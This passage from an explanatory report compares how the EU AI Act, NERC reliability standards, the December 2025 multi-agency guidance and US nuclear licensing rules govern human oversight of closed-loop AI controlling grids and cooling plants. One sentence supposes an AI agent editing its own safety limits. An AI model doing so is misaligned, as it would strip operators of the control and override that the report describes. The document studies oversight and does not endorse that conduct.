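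| Menu of grid plans, like TenneT's GridOptions | Unclear | It helps to prevent overloads, but an operator chooses the plan |
| Closed-loop AI that reroutes power to relieve overloads | Probably high-risk | It acts directly to prevent damage |
| Learned safety filter that checks a planner's commands | Probably high-risk | It exists to prevent harm |

GridOptions may not be exempt even though it uses no machine learning, because the 2026 amendments list search and optimisation as AI technologies. The last row shows that the law could, oddly, regulate a filter more strictly than the planner it guards. A company could avoid the stricter regulation by replacing the learned filter with fixed limits on commands, but these offer weaker protection.

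The draft is only an interpretation of the AI Act. A companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. *AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, still expects the guidelines to influence how regulators enforce the Act. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the software vendor Secure Privacy, gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

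The infrastructure category in Annex III of the EU AI Act covers road traffic but not rail, so it excludes railway signalling. The Act deals with AI in rail equipment through product law. Only a few of its articles apply directly to that equipment, and the article on human oversight is not among them. The EU plans to add equivalent requirements to rail law "in due course".

### What Article 14 requires

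Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
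- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

None of this requires a person to approve each command. A closed-loop planner can comply if someone can monitor, override and stop it. For a cooling plant, a safe halt could mean returning to its ordinary control rules. A safe halt is harder to define on an overloaded grid, where stopping the planner and doing nothing may let a line disconnect.

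Article 14 also sets no response time. Suppose an operator has two minutes to stop a bad switching action but needs five to recognise it. The stop button works, but the operator will press it too late. A regulator could argue that this oversight isn't "effective", the word the Act uses, but could not cite a specific time limit. For AI that identifies people by their faces or other biometric data, the same article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but there is no comparable rule for infrastructure.

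Providers of infrastructure AI also check their own compliance. Among the AI uses listed in Annex III, the 2026 amendments provide for outside assessment only of biometric systems. A utility will therefore rely mostly on its supplier's assessment, unless it runs its own tests or a regulator investigates.

The amendments also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Companies that supply or use any kind of AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For high-risk systems, Article 26 sets a stronger requirement that overseers be competent, though it doesn't define "necessary" competence.

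### When the rules start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates. The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

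Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a type and model, including units sold later. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a grid planner in November 2027, it can still sell the same design to private utilities in 2032 without meeting Article 14.

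The AI Act is less clear about a planner that retrains every day, as the one in the Trane trials did. Its recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules). An exempt system never had to have this assessment, so there is nothing to compare the new version with.

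### Who can cut off customers in North America?

The reliability rules that gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to respond in August 2003 were voluntary. Congress changed the law in 2005, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007. NERC writes the standards, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them for the United States, and companies that break them can be fined. Canadian provinces adopt them under their own laws.

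The TOP-001 standard requires the company operating a transmission network to act, or instruct others to act, to keep its area reliable. Generating and distribution companies must obey these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The IRO-001 standard gives similar authority to reliability coordinators, the role MISO had in 2003.

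Transmission operators have the authority to disconnect customers, and EOP-011 requires them to prepare for it with emergency plans that include manual load shedding under an operator's control. They must be able to shed load quickly enough for the emergency, and manual shedding should overlap as little as possible with automatic load shedding. FirstEnergy would have struggled to meet this requirement because its operators could open few breakers remotely. If exceeding a limit could cause a cascade over a wide area, the standards allow no more than 30 minutes to get back within it.

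These standards neither forbid closed-loop AI nor expressly permit it. Grids already rely on secondary controllers and relays that act without human approval, and the grid company remains responsible for the result. The same would presumably apply if an AI planner opened one of the company's own busbar couplers.

NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by "operating personnel", and a system operator as an individual. If an AI agent at a transmission company messaged another company's power station to cut its output, the station apparently wouldn't have to obey until a person issued the command. PER-003 also requires companies to fill their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, so an AI agent couldn't replace them. This reading rests on definitions that predate language-model agents, and NERC could change them.

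A closed-loop planner would also have to meet NERC's cybersecurity standards if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. The standards require controls on access to the system and changes to its software, which would help prevent an agent from editing its own limits.

NERC's November 2024 white paper was an early attempt to apply these principles to real-time operations. It warned against adopting AI to avoid human involvement but created no obligations. Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* reports that NERC later told the US Energy Department that AI can support grid operations, planning, regulation and security, and that NERC would monitor the risks.

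NERC's guideline of May 2026 concerns large electricity users such as data centres. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026) reports that NERC has seen such customers cut their demand, or make it oscillate, within seconds, leaving grid operators little or no time to respond. An AI planner that shifts computing work between data centres could cause a similar swing without sending any command to the grid. The guideline is voluntary and addresses the owners and developers of these sites and equipment manufacturers, as well as registered grid companies. Morgan Lewis sees a hint that NERC may eventually require large users to register, which would bring them under binding standards.

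### The December 2025 guidance

In December 2025, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI in operational technology. The agencies survey AI uses by Purdue level and advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce plausible but false answers.

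The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. This is not a ban, and they use "human in the loop" loosely. For an AI that changes control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or changes of state that give a person the chance to intervene. A closed-loop planner that handed over to an operator whenever the water got too warm might satisfy this, even though no one would review its ordinary commands before they took effect.

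The agencies' advice on fallback is firmer. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and a company should decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before it makes that switch. Operators should be able to disable AI features that suppliers build into equipment. Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate thermometer reading or a machine's vibration.

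The agencies also ask companies to log the AI's inputs and outputs, and to give it an identity separate from those of people and other machines. These measures would provide much of the record that accident investigators need.

The agencies recommend favouring systems that push data out of the plant, so that the AI has no permanent connection back in. This works well for an AI that predicts equipment failures or advises an operator. It conflicts with cloud-based control, because a planner that runs in a distant data centre, as Google's does, needs a route into the plant for its commands. A company could instead run the planner inside the building, as NTT DATA does in Bonn, but someone would still have to protect the connection that brings in software updates.

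The agencies also provide a worked example, in which a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and a 10 percent improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. The company also requires false alarms to be rare, so that they don't tire the operators. But no target measures whether staff would notice a wrong prediction, even though the agencies warn elsewhere that people may rely too much on AI. The document is advisory, so companies don't have to follow it.

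### Stricter rules for reactors

Nuclear power has much stricter rules about who may control the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing licence conditions (section 50.54 of its regulations) allow only licensed operators, and trainees under supervision, to work a reactor's controls. No one may operate anything else that could change the reactor's power without the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. An AI planner on the grid therefore couldn't reduce a reactor's output by itself, even if the change was small and safe.

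A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever a reactor is running. A station with one running reactor needs at least two operators and two senior operators on each shift. Candidates for a licence must pass a written examination and an operating test, usually with a simulator. To keep the licence active, operators normally have to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. They also take regular operating tests. These rules address Bainbridge's worry about fading skills more directly than anything in the AI Act.

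In an emergency, the rules give a senior operator the authority to approve a reasonable departure from the licence conditions if it is needed to protect the public and no action that complies with them would be enough.

In May 2025, the US president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026, so the details may change. The European Commission excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production from the high-risk infrastructure category in Annex III of the EU AI Act, since other laws cover them. AI in the purely electrical parts of a nuclear station could still be high-risk.

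### What the texts leave open

| Question | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | NERC standards | December 2025 guidance | US reactor rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast must people respond? | No time given | At most 30 minutes for the most dangerous limits | Each company chooses its thresholds | The safety analysis for each plant sets times for key actions |
| How many people? | No number | Certified staff in real-time positions, but no general minimum | No number | A minimum for each shift |
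| How competent? | "Necessary" competence and training | A certificate and continuing training | Training in AI and in manual control | A licence, examinations and recent shifts |
| What proves that people catch the AI's mistakes? | No set test | No test specific to AI | Tests of the AI, but none of the operators | Simulator tests of operators, but none specific to AI |

The last row has the largest gap. Even the reactor rules, which test people most thoroughly, only cover how they handle a fault in the plant. The simulator studies of nuclear crews had the same limitation.

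### Should the rules be firmer?

Companies have grounds for wanting flexibility, because they can't easily design for a legal test that is still being written. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules. The European Union accepted part of their case, finding that the missing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

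A single oversight rule would also not suit every kind of plant. Requiring approval of every command would make closed-loop cooling pointless and could delay an urgent action on a grid. Reactor-style staffing would be far too expensive for a chiller plant. Filling four posts around the clock takes about 20 people, while the 900 megawatt-hours a year that Equinix reported saving in Frankfurt would be worth about €135,000 at €150 per megawatt-hour. Fixed costs like these would hurt smaller companies most.

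One argument for firmer rules is that the AI Act lets the provider determine a system's intended purpose. A supplier therefore has an incentive to describe a planner as an energy optimiser, even if a bad setpoint could cut off a town's water. Another is that terms such as "necessary competence" let a company name an overseer who is certified and able to stop the system but has no time to do so. The companies that most need advice are also the least likely to follow it when it is voluntary.

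The 2003 blackout only partly supports this case. A binding 30-minute rule would not have helped FirstEnergy's operators learn that their alarms had failed. Binding requirements for simulator training and load-shedding equipment would have been more useful, because the company would have had to pay for both before the emergency.

Regulators can require a result without prescribing the method. NERC, for example, gives a company 30 minutes to get back within a limit but lets it choose whether to redispatch generators, switch lines or disconnect customers. For AI oversight, a regulator could similarly require evidence that either operators or automatic safeguards stop bad commands in time. A cooling plant with a well-tested fallback might pass without anyone watching it continuously. A grid company that relied on its operators to catch a planner's mistakes would have to show that they can do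 so in time.
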